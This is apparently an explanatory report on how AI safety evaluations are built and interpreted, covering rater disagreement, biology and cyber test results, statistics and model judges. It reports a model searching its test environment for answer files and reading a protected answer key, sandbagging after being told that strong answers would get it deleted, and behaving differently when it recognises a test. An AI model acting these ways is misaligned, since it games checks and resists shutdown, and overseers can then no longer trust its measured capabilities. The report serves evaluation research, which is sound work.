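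Raters also disagreed widely within each demographic group. Overall agreement in the image study was 0.24 on a chance-corrected measure, and average agreement within groups was about the same. Some narrower groups, such as young Black raters, agreed with one another noticeably more than with everyone else. But a study that recruits one person from each group does not capture that group's view. Homan and colleagues recommend large, varied rater pools and, if money is short, more raters for each output even if each person labels fewer outputs.

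### Disagreement as error and as information

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between raters as error. If every output has one correct label, evaluators should respond to disagreement by training raters better, removing careless ones and deciding the label by vote.

There is good evidence that some disagreement is error. When Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated their experiment after four months, 19 raters took part again. Eleven contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Each conversation came with 25 questions, so ten contradictions may be only a small share of a person's answers. But 3,199 contradictions is equivalent to reversing every answer for about 128 conversations.

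The opposing view is that disagreement can show who is harmed. If most Black raters find a reply about lynching unsafe and most White raters do not, a single label discards information that a developer needs. Some disagreement also comes from ambiguous outputs. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text coding in general, 165 online workers disagreed more about ambiguous texts than about clear ones, as attentive workers would be expected to. But their agreement with other human coders was consistently low, even on the easier texts, so ambiguity explained only part of the disagreement.

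*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement between raters. Raters may misunderstand the task, the labelling rules may be ambiguous, or raters may hold different values. To look for these causes in the DICES data, the researchers had a language model list features of each conversation, such as whether the user asked for advice or the chatbot changed the subject. They then fitted a simple set of rules to each rater's labels and compared it with the rules fitted to the expert labels.

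Some raters marked conversations unsafe because of what the user said, even though their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix this misunderstanding. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful remark. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so its writers needed to decide how to classify them.

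Differences in values are harder to resolve. In one conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe medical advice, while those with less education tended to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had passed. They suggest adding those groups' rules to the majority's, so that a scorer also flags anything one of the groups would flag. This would protect minorities better but also block more harmless output, including output that other members of the same groups want. The researchers also warn against using group patterns to predict an individual's judgement.

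The two views conflict when evaluators decide whom to exclude. When preparing the DICES data, Homan and colleagues looked for people who disagreed with the others unusually often, worked at odd speeds, or kept giving the same answer. Someone with rare but sincere views could fail the disagreement check, so the team read the responses of everyone flagged before removing anyone, which is slower but safer than an automatic cutoff.

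Which view is right depends largely on the criterion. Whether a news story gives the wrong election date is a matter of fact, so raters can be mistaken about it. For a criterion such as "demeaning to disabled people", the reactions of disabled people are part of the evidence. Even then, a rating shows what someone thinks of an output, not that the output hurt anyone. Some raters in the image study explained their scores by how they imagined other people would be affected.

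### What expert raters can verify

Some questions require knowledge that most people lack. If a chatbot tells a user how much of a medicine to take, a lay rater can see that the answer gives a dose and no warning, but a pharmacist can tell whether the dose is dangerous. A doctor could say whether the suggestion of tea for a cough might harm the patient. Medical training gives less authority on whether a chatbot should offer health advice at all, which is a question of policy.

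Expert judgement matters most when a criterion concerns dangerous capabilities. A lay rater may not notice that an authoritative-sounding answer about a pathogen is useless. Google's test of Gemini on weapons risks relied on experts for this kind of judgement. A biologist can spot an invented fact or a missing step without trying the procedure. But experts tend to fill gaps from their own knowledge, so their approval does not prove that a novice could use the answer.

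For DICES, in-house safety policy experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert gave each label and five others verified it. These labels differed from the crowd's majority vote for 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round.

For images, the pattern was reversed. Rastogi and colleagues found in 2024 that, for 25% of the images, most of the trained policy raters chose "safe" but the most common rating from the diverse pool was "harmful", often because of stereotypes. The researchers had chosen images on which the policy raters disagreed with each other or with the person who submitted the image, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample. Still, policy experts are good at applying the policy they know, but they may miss harms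 that it leaves out.

Evaluators should also check annotators' claims of expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", local students labelled sentences more accurately than online workers who described themselves as experts in English.

### The costs of annotation

Cheap labels can end up costing more once poor work is discarded. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* reports that online workers were paid $40.98 per 100 examples, but the work of 23 out of 41 people had to be discarded. This raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, compared with $68.75 for local students. The task was unrelated to harm, but the same calculation applies to any labelling project.

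Using many raters costs even more. Rastogi and colleagues paid each of 637 participants $22.50 for a session that lasted 37 minutes on average. That comes to about $14,300, or about $14 per image, before any platform fees. Evaluators who wanted to repeat this for every new version of a model would soon look for a cheaper method.

Annotation is also slow. In DICES, raters took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that pace, one person would need almost 12 hours to rate all 350 conversations, and 123 people each rating all of them would need more than 1,400 hours in total.

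The work may also harm raters, because it can involve hours of hate speech or violent and sexual images. Rastogi and colleagues first showed raters only the prompt, then let them choose whether to view the image or skip it. The two vendors that supplied many of the raters for Parrish and colleagues offer counselling or other confidential support. One lets raters withdraw at any time without consequences, and the other limits screen time and rotates tasks. These descriptions do not show how well the measures work.

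Protecting raters could also affect the labels. One of the vendors interviews candidates to assess whether they can cope with disturbing material. People who cope well may be less likely to call an output harmful, and the people it would hurt most may never join the panel.

A newer problem is that raters can have an AI system do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen responses they believed came from a language model. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Neither is proof, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Twenty-five of the 44 had excluded suspect responses, and six had kept some without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 respondents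 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

The survey dealt with written answers, but a rater who only clicks "harmful" or "harmless" leaves no writing style to examine, so AI use may be harder to detect in harm labelling. Researchers can disable copying and pasting or warn people not to use AI, but a determined worker can get around both.

Some evaluators show raters a model's suggested label to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. Grading models against these labels raised their scores on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels. A developer who checks an AI scorer against such labels may be measuring how well the scorer agrees with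 another AI system.

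## Automated tests with fixed questions and tasks

Automated evaluations don't need a panel of raters, so evaluators can easily give every new model the same questions or tasks. The result is usually a percentage, which depends on both the model and the evaluators' choices.

### The steps of an automated evaluation

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out many of these choices. It describes Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the AI company Reflection, and compares it with 12 other open models on tests of biological and chemical knowledge.

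Evaluators first choose the test's questions or tasks, called items. Reflection used 107 text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and left out the 172 that include images, so its scores do not apply to the full test.

Next, they fix the prompt, which specifies the answer format, and settings such as the maximum response length. Reflection used each model's recommended settings and highest reasoning effort, with a limit of 65,536 tokens per response.

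Evaluators also decide how much elicitation to do. For the biology questions, Reflection gave the models no tools, worked examples or chances to correct mistakes.

They then collect answers. Reflection ran each biology test three times to allow for variation.

A program scores the answers. Three of the biology tests use exact matching. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. If only B and E are true, "B and E" scores 1 and "B" alone scores 0. Accuracy is the number of exact matches divided by the number of answers. Free-text answers usually need a model judge, which also makes errors.

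Finally, evaluators choose how to combine the scores. In a test of DNA design, Beam made three attempts at each of ten tasks. It passed 23 times, failed five times and ran out of time twice. Reflection excluded the two timeouts and reported a success rate of 82.1%. Counting them as failures would give 76.7%. Beam also solved every task at least once, so the success rate is 100% for someone who can try each task three times.

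### Question sets that stand in for hazardous knowledge

A test that asked a model for a working weapon design would be dangerous to write and score, so evaluators ask about related knowledge instead. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio makes several of these tests. Its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory work with viruses but leaves out overtly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods. World-Class Biology (WCB) requires free-text answers that depend on rare expertise. For chemistry, Reflection used WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions.

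In April 2026, SecureBio ran its four tests on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows those results beside the ones in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best of 13 open models | GPT-5.5 before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| HPCT | 31% | 61% | 61% | 64.7% |
| MBCT | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| WCB | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 53.2% |
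| WMDP-Chem | none given | 62.4% | 78.2% | not tested |

The expert figure for VCT is the experts' average score on the text questions. For the other tests, it is a score that SecureBio says is above the median expert score (HPCT and MBCT) or the mean expert score (WCB).

Beam and GPT-5.5 both scored 52% on VCT, but on different versions of the test. Beam answered only text questions from a July 2026 release, while GPT-5.5 answered an earlier set of 322 questions, some with images.

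The scoring format also affects what a percentage means. Random guessing on WMDP-Chem scores 25% on average, because each question has four options. Beam's 62.4% is about what a model would score if it knew half the answers and guessed the rest. Guessing hardly helps with exact matching. Someone who flips a coin for each statement has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right on a four-statement question, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all ten right on a ten-statement question. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get only about 53% of six-statement questions right, if its mistakes were unrelated.

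The experts worked under fairly generous conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a baseline in the same format, in which experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. SecureBio also matched questions to experts' fields. Beam scored far higher than the experts, even though it had no web access.

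These results are strong evidence that models can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, but they don't show that a model could help a beginner complete that work. Showing that would require a trial with human users.

### A simulated attack on a network

Some harms require a long series of actions, which a question set cannot test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that models try to break into. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

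The evaluators tell the model to attack, give it access to the network and count the steps it completes. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

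AISI also gives models shorter tasks called capture-the-flag challenges, in which they exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges. But these challenges test skills in isolation, so a model could do well on them and still lose track of a long attack.

The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because it has no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

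AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

### How much ten attempts can show

Going from 3 successes to 6 looks like a large improvement, but it could be partly or entirely luck. To see how much luck might matter, evaluators can calculate the standard error of a proportion:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

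Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above it. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the standard error is 0.145 and the interval is 2% to 58%.

This shortcut works badly for small samples. If a model succeeded in all ten attempts, the standard error would be zero, as if ten attempts had proved that the model never fails. The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

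(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the April result gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The May result gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. Both intervals include every success rate from 31% to 60%, so the two versions could be equally good at this task.

Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to compare the results directly. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If chance alone had divided those successes, one version would have had at least three more than the other about 37% of the time. Ten attempts with each version are therefore too few to establish the improvement. Evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

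The newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This is further evidence that it was better than the older version. But the intervals for The Last Ones reflect only chance variation between attempts on that network. More attempts would narrow them but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network.

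Small question sets also make scores uncertain. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on VCT as 52.0% ± 0.3%, based on at least ten runs. That margin leaves out the uncertainty from having only 322 questions. If those questions are a random sample of all the virology questions someone could ask, the margin could be as much as 5.5 points. On HPCT, which has 100 questions, the top five open models all scored between 60% and 61%, so Beam's first place is little evidence that it is better than the other four.

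### Leaked and faulty items

A test loses its value if its items end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model could answer half the questions from general knowledge but has memorised the answers to 20% of the test. It would score 60%, and a reader couldn't tell from the score that memorisation had added 10 points. WMDP-Chem is particularly vulnerable to contamination because its questions and answers are public, though this doesn't show that any of the models were trained on them.

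Some test makers keep their items private. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biosecurity evaluations, is available only under restricted access, apart from two published examples. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the VCT questions are also meant to have answers that nobody can find online. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the items for mistakes.

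Models can also look for answers during a test. Reflection read the records of the DNA design tasks and found that Beam had searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, but had found nothing useful. In a separate behavioural test, Beam read a protected answer key after working out its own answers, but did not change its answers.

Faulty items can push scores down. If the answer key is wrong for 10 questions out of 100, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. Instructions can also lower scores. Reflection used software that prompted models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where "$LETTERS" stood for their choices. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program treated their answers as missing. Reflection fixed this by removing the dollar sign before scoring.

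A task can also fail to test what its designers intended. AISI built Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, and AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Low expert scores deserve scrutiny for the same reason. If virologists correctly answer only about a fifth of the questions in their own field, the questions may be very hard, or some of the official answers may be debatable. Experts wrote and reviewed the VCT questions, which makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

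### Scores at the ceiling

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer show which one is better or how much they have improved. AISI uses a set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time.

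AISI therefore knows that these models can handle tasks of that length, but not at what length they would start to fail. Even with six successes out of six, the Wilson interval for the success rate on similar tasks is 61% to 100%.

A model can outperform every human expert on a test and still have room to improve its score. When VCT came out in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own fields, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and outperformed all of them. A later model that scored 80% would rank no higher among the experts, although its score would show the improvement.

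Evaluators can respond by writing harder items. AISI is building new simulated networks and adding active defences to its tests.

### Wording and language

Most safety tests use only one wording of each question, usually in English. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording and language affect how safely models respond. They took 370 harmful requests and wrote each in five forms: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. They gave all five forms to five models and used a model to judge which responses were unsafe.

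No form was consistently the most dangerous. Translating the requests into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of unsafe responses from 7.6% to 13.5%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe response to 27.8% of requests in at least one of the five forms, almost twice its rate for the standard wording.

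This count can only rise as researchers add more forms, so part of the increase might come from asking more often. To check, Zhou and colleagues gave two of the models the standard wording five times, using settings that minimise randomness. The text of the answers varied, but repetition did not turn a safe answer into an unsafe one for any of the 370 requests.

The average rate of unsafe responses stayed between 8% and 13% for every form, so the standard wording gives a reasonable estimate of the average across models, but a poor estimate of how many requests could produce harm if the user rephrased them. The models were several generations old by 2026, and three of the four alternative forms relied on the same Chinese translation software, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or other languages.

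### Elicitation effort

A model may fail a task because the evaluators stopped it too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, although they used only 12 of its problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, a larger limit added 11.9 points. It added only about 0.3 points on tests of medicine and software engineering.

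Newer models generally reached higher scores when they had a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A test with a small budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessors than it is.

Allowing more attempts also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, by 9.3 points when the model received no feedback and by 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of up to 999 submissions was correct. That scoring rule makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but less sense for advice about growing a virus, because a beginner may be unable to tell which answer is correct.

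A model's score also depends on the software used to run it. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps.

Evaluators sometimes limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. AISI sets the limit at 2.5 million when it tracks progress on its shorter cyber tasks, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a trend. A low limit is useful for comparing models, but estimating what a well-funded attacker could do requires a high one.

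### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. Researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that Claude Opus 4.6 shows when it recognises an evaluation. This led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the company's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The effect on other evaluations was limited.

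Developers can also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. Reflection measured how often Beam mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in response to ordinary user prompts. The rates were similar except in tests that used adversarial prompts, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was trying to get around its rules. But, as Reflection acknowledges, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

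For dangerous capabilities, the bigger worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Reflection told Beam that showing advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, and Beam gave wrong answers often enough for the researchers to study the behaviour. A second model that read Beam's output detected the sandbagging with high accuracy. Another open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, rarely sandbagged. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag under an explicit threat, but not whether it does so in ordinary tests.

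Good behaviour in a test is also limited evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and tells readers to consider this result alongside the findings on test recognition.

### What a low score shows

A low score shows that a particular version of a model did badly on particular items under particular conditions. The cause may be a lack of capability, weak elicitation, or something else.

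Refusal is one of the most common problems with these tests. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in HPCT. If a model refuses 90% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 7%, which is almost useless as a measure of its knowledge. Evaluators can leave refusals out of the calculation, but the remaining questions may be easier than the ones the model refused. They can also switch off safety filters, as SecureBio did with the external biological filter for GPT-5.5.

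A response that includes a refusal may still provide some of the requested help. On some of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 gave a refusal and then an "alternative" that solved part of the original problem. On one task, it gave a refusal in every run and still earned points.

A model may also fail every attempt by chance. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 successes in 10 attempts is 0% to 28%. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts with a 10% chance each time would almost certainly succeed at least once.

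Low scores also go out of date. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower in April, but by May a newer version had finished it three times.

A low score is more informative when evaluators have removed refusals, given the model a large budget and many attempts, and confirmed that the test items work. A result from a small budget can still be useful because it indicates what people with few resources could get from the model. High scores are easier to interpret. If a model takes over a simulated network without leaked answers, it has shown that it can do so under those conditions.

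### The case for fixed tests

Despite these problems, fixed tests let evaluators run the same items on every model with the same settings, a consistency that is hard to match with human raters and red teams. SecureBio uses one standard procedure to score models from nine companies, covering more than three years, so its results can show that models have overtaken experts and continue to improve.

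Repeating a fixed test usually takes little compute or staff time. However, an attempt at The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens, and experts have to spend hours setting a baseline for some AISI tasks.

Giving models the same questions also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose model A answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 45. If they took separate random sets of questions, this gap could easily be luck. But if they took the same test and differed on only 20 questions, with A right on 15 and B right on 5, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

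Outsiders can also inspect a question set. Epoch AI says public benchmarks are the only biological risk evaluations in use whose results it can clearly interpret, because they usually come with example questions. Other tests often come with too little detail for readers to tell what a score represents.

These advantages depend on complete reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how three developers reported results from VCT. Google gave confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human baseline, while the reports on Claude Opus 4 and o3 gave the baseline but no intervals. Two of the three had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

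## Building automated evaluations from human labels

Because human labels are slow and costly to collect, developers can use one set of them to build a test that runs without people. The four main ways to do this are to freeze a set of prompts that people have labelled, to train a classifier on labelled outputs, to write a rubric for a model judge and check it against labels, and to have a model write test items and ask people to throw out the bad ones.

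### Freezing a set of prompts

In the simplest method, people write or collect prompts and label each one, for example as a harmful or harmless request. The evaluators then stop changing the set, so every model gets the same prompts. The labels determine how to interpret the responses, since a refusal counts in a model's favour if the request is harmful and against it if the request is harmless.

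In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) built a set like this for South Asia. Researchers who knew the region's politics and society wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste discrimination and health misinformation, including 125 harmless prompts and 45 deliberately tricky ones. Native speakers translated all 500 into 12 languages, and bilingual reviewers checked 50 to 100 of the translations in each language. Ten models produced 60,000 responses to the prompts.

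Responses to a frozen set still have to be scored. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had GPT-4o label each one as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. To check these labels, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of the responses, balanced across languages, models and types of harm. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators averaged 0.64. Agreement among the annotators was 0.67, so GPT-4o agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

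That may still not be good enough for the study's main finding, which is that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. If a model behaved identically in every language and the judge labelled 84% of its responses correctly, with random errors, all 12 labels would match for only about 12% of prompts. Real errors are probably less random, because a judge that mislabels a response in Hindi may also mislabel the same response in Urdu, but some of the apparent inconsistency could still come from the judge.

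A frozen set typically fails by going out of date. StrongREJECT, for example, comes with 313 forbidden requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) warn in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that companies can change what they forbid, as OpenAI did when it lifted its ban on military uses.

### Training a classifier

Evaluators can also have people label outputs and then train a classifier to reproduce the labels.

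Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built the best-known example, the classifier in *HarmBench*, to score attacks on language models. They spent several months writing its criterion, adding rules whenever they found an output the existing rules did not cover. Under the final version, a response counts if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if its code has errors, but not if it only discusses the harmful thing.

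People labelled 600 outputs, too few to train a classifier well. The researchers therefore used these labels to tune a GPT-4 prompt, then used GPT-4 to label the training data. In each of 15 rounds, they generated 10,000 to 15,000 outputs from 10 to 20 chatbots and labelled them with both GPT-4 and a much smaller model, Llama 2 13B. Where the two labels differed, they added the output to the training data with GPT-4's label. They then retrained the small model from its original state. The final model's labels matched the majority human label on 93.2% of the 600 outputs, compared with 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 prompt and 69.9% for phrase matching.

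Mazeika and colleagues had tuned GPT-4's instructions on the same 600 outputs they used to measure the 93.2%, so it is not a result on held-out data. They also do not report who labelled the outputs or how often the raters agreed. However, the classifier still did well when Souly and colleagues tested it on their own human labels, with an average error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A classifier trained this way tends to copy its teacher's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues trained a second classifier for researchers to use while developing attacks, so that nobody would tune an attack against the official one. It used a different base model and half of the training data. The official classifier made 41 errors on the 600 outputs, and the second classifier made 26 of the same errors. If the errors had been unrelated, the classifiers would have shared fewer than five, though Mazeika and colleagues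 considered the two classifiers distinct enough.

One advantage of training a small model is that anyone can keep a copy of it, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its servers. Even so, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that evaluators now mostly prompt general-purpose models such as GPT to judge safety.

### Writing a rubric for a model judge

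A rubric breaks the criterion into questions that a model judge answers with scores. Evaluators run the judge on outputs that people have labelled, read the cases where its scores differ from the labels, and revise the rubric until the two agree often enough.

StrongREJECT's rubric, described earlier, covers whether a response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. To test it, Souly and colleagues hired five raters through Labelbox, a data-labelling company, who scored 1,361 responses before the $2,500 budget ran out. The responses came from four models under 17 kinds of attack. The researchers included one model with its safety training removed because the other three rarely gave harmful answers. They used the median of the five raters' scores as the reference label for each response.

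With the rubric, GPT-4o-mini's scores differed from the reference labels by an average of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a point on the raters' five-point scale. This average overstates the judge's accuracy on harmful material. The paper's figures imply that the raters gave about three quarters of the responses the lowest possible score, which is easy to match. On the rest, the average error was 0.196, or about four fifths of a point, which was still the smallest among the nine scorers compared.

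Souly and colleagues then labelled about 15,000 responses with the rubric judge and used these labels to train Gemma 2B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. The trained model's average error was 0.084 on the human-labelled responses, which the researchers had kept out of its training data.

Other researchers have since adapted the rubric. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, replaced the question about how convincing a response is with one about how correct it is. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) kept the original questions but counted any score above 0 as a failure, with 0.5 as a second, more severe cutoff. People checked some of that study's results, but not the StrongREJECT judge. Either change could affect how closely the judge agrees with people. A judge that rates correctness,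 for example, has to know the subject. The 2024 agreement figures may therefore not apply to these versions.

Experts can also write the rubric themselves, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025 to test how models handle health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Several physicians also validated a core set of 34 criteria for critical behaviours. Among other things, the benchmark tests whether a model recognises an emergency and asks for missing details, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

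A rubric judge typically misses whatever the rubric's writers left out. If no criterion mentions a dangerous drug interaction, a response can omit it without losing points. Rubrics can also leave out whole subjects. *MoveBench* (2026) introduces a rubric for sports and health coaching, arguing that HealthBench and similar tests assess models mainly as sources of information and do not test the exercise plans that models give people over time.

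### Having a model write the items

Writing thousands of test items by hand takes months. Evaluators can instead describe what they want to test, have a model write the items, and ask people to reject the bad ones. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which included about 24,500 items on the risks of advanced AI. The practice has since spread. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* estimates that 45% of the benchmarks in one database of safety tests contain items written by models.

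To filter scenarios for *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), the researchers had five crowdworkers rate each one. They rejected a scenario if a majority found fault with it on any quality question or if no majority agreed. They had doubts about these ratings, so they also tried using a model as the filter. They compared the two filters using their own labels as the ground truth, though with only 30 examples for one type of scenario.

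They cared most about bad items that get through the filter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 items and 200 are bad. A filter that catches 80% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones leaves 800 items, of which 5% are bad. A stricter filter that catches 95% of the bad items but rejects 30% of the good ones leaves 570, of which fewer than 2% are bad. The stricter filter is usually better, because the model can easily write more items.

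Filtering items one at a time does not catch faults in the set as a whole, such as repetition. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 model-written prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, asked for bomb-making instructions. Another set included a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. Dev, in *Can we rely on model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, writes that model-written items often have formatting errors, invented facts and a distinctive style. These flaws could change how a model responds, and a developer might then release an unsafe model because it passed the evaluation.

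Newer tools generate new tests, and people check the scores. Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released through Anthropic, writes scenarios from a researcher's description of a behaviour and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Gupta and colleagues report that its scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp et al., 2026) uses a similar approach for AI counsellors. It starts with 28 harmful behaviours, which combine seven kinds of harm with four roles a counsellor might play in causing it. GPT-4o-mini plays the client, revises the conversation if the counsellor has not yet done enough harm, and judges the result. The paper reports strong agreement between this judge and people. But one model does all three jobs, so a type of harm it does not recognise could be missing from both the conversations and the scores.

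### From raw judgements to a released test

Suppose evaluators want an automated test for fake election stories like the one about Millbrook. They have 1,000 responses from several chatbots, 20 to each of 50 requests. Five raters grade every response from 0 to 4, and the evaluators take the median. They count a median of 3 or 4 as harmful, which gives them 200 harmful responses.

They first split the data by request, because responses to the same request resemble one another. The 600 responses to 30 of the requests become the tuning set, and the 400 responses to the other 20 become the test set. If the stories about the flooded polling station were divided between the two sets, a judge tuned on some of them would label the rest more accurately than it would label responses to new requests.

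Next, the evaluators tune a model judge. Its first version gives high grades to any story that quotes an official, even one that gets the town's name wrong. They reword its instructions, run it again and read the remaining disagreements. After several versions, the judge agrees with the raters on 97% of the tuning set.

Some of that agreement is luck. Suppose evaluators try 20 versions of a judge on the same 100 labels, and each version's true accuracy is 90%. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best one will typically score about 95%. More labels reduce this effect but do not remove it, so the evaluators still need the test set, and they should use it only once.

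On the 400 test responses, the judge flags 70 of the 80 harmful stories and 12 of the 320 harmless ones. It agrees with the raters 94.5% of the time, but it misses one harmful story in eight. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of harmful stories it flags is about 78% to 93%. If the evaluators rewrote the instructions to catch the ten missed stories, the test set would become part of the tuning data, and they would need newly labeled responses for an unbiased result.

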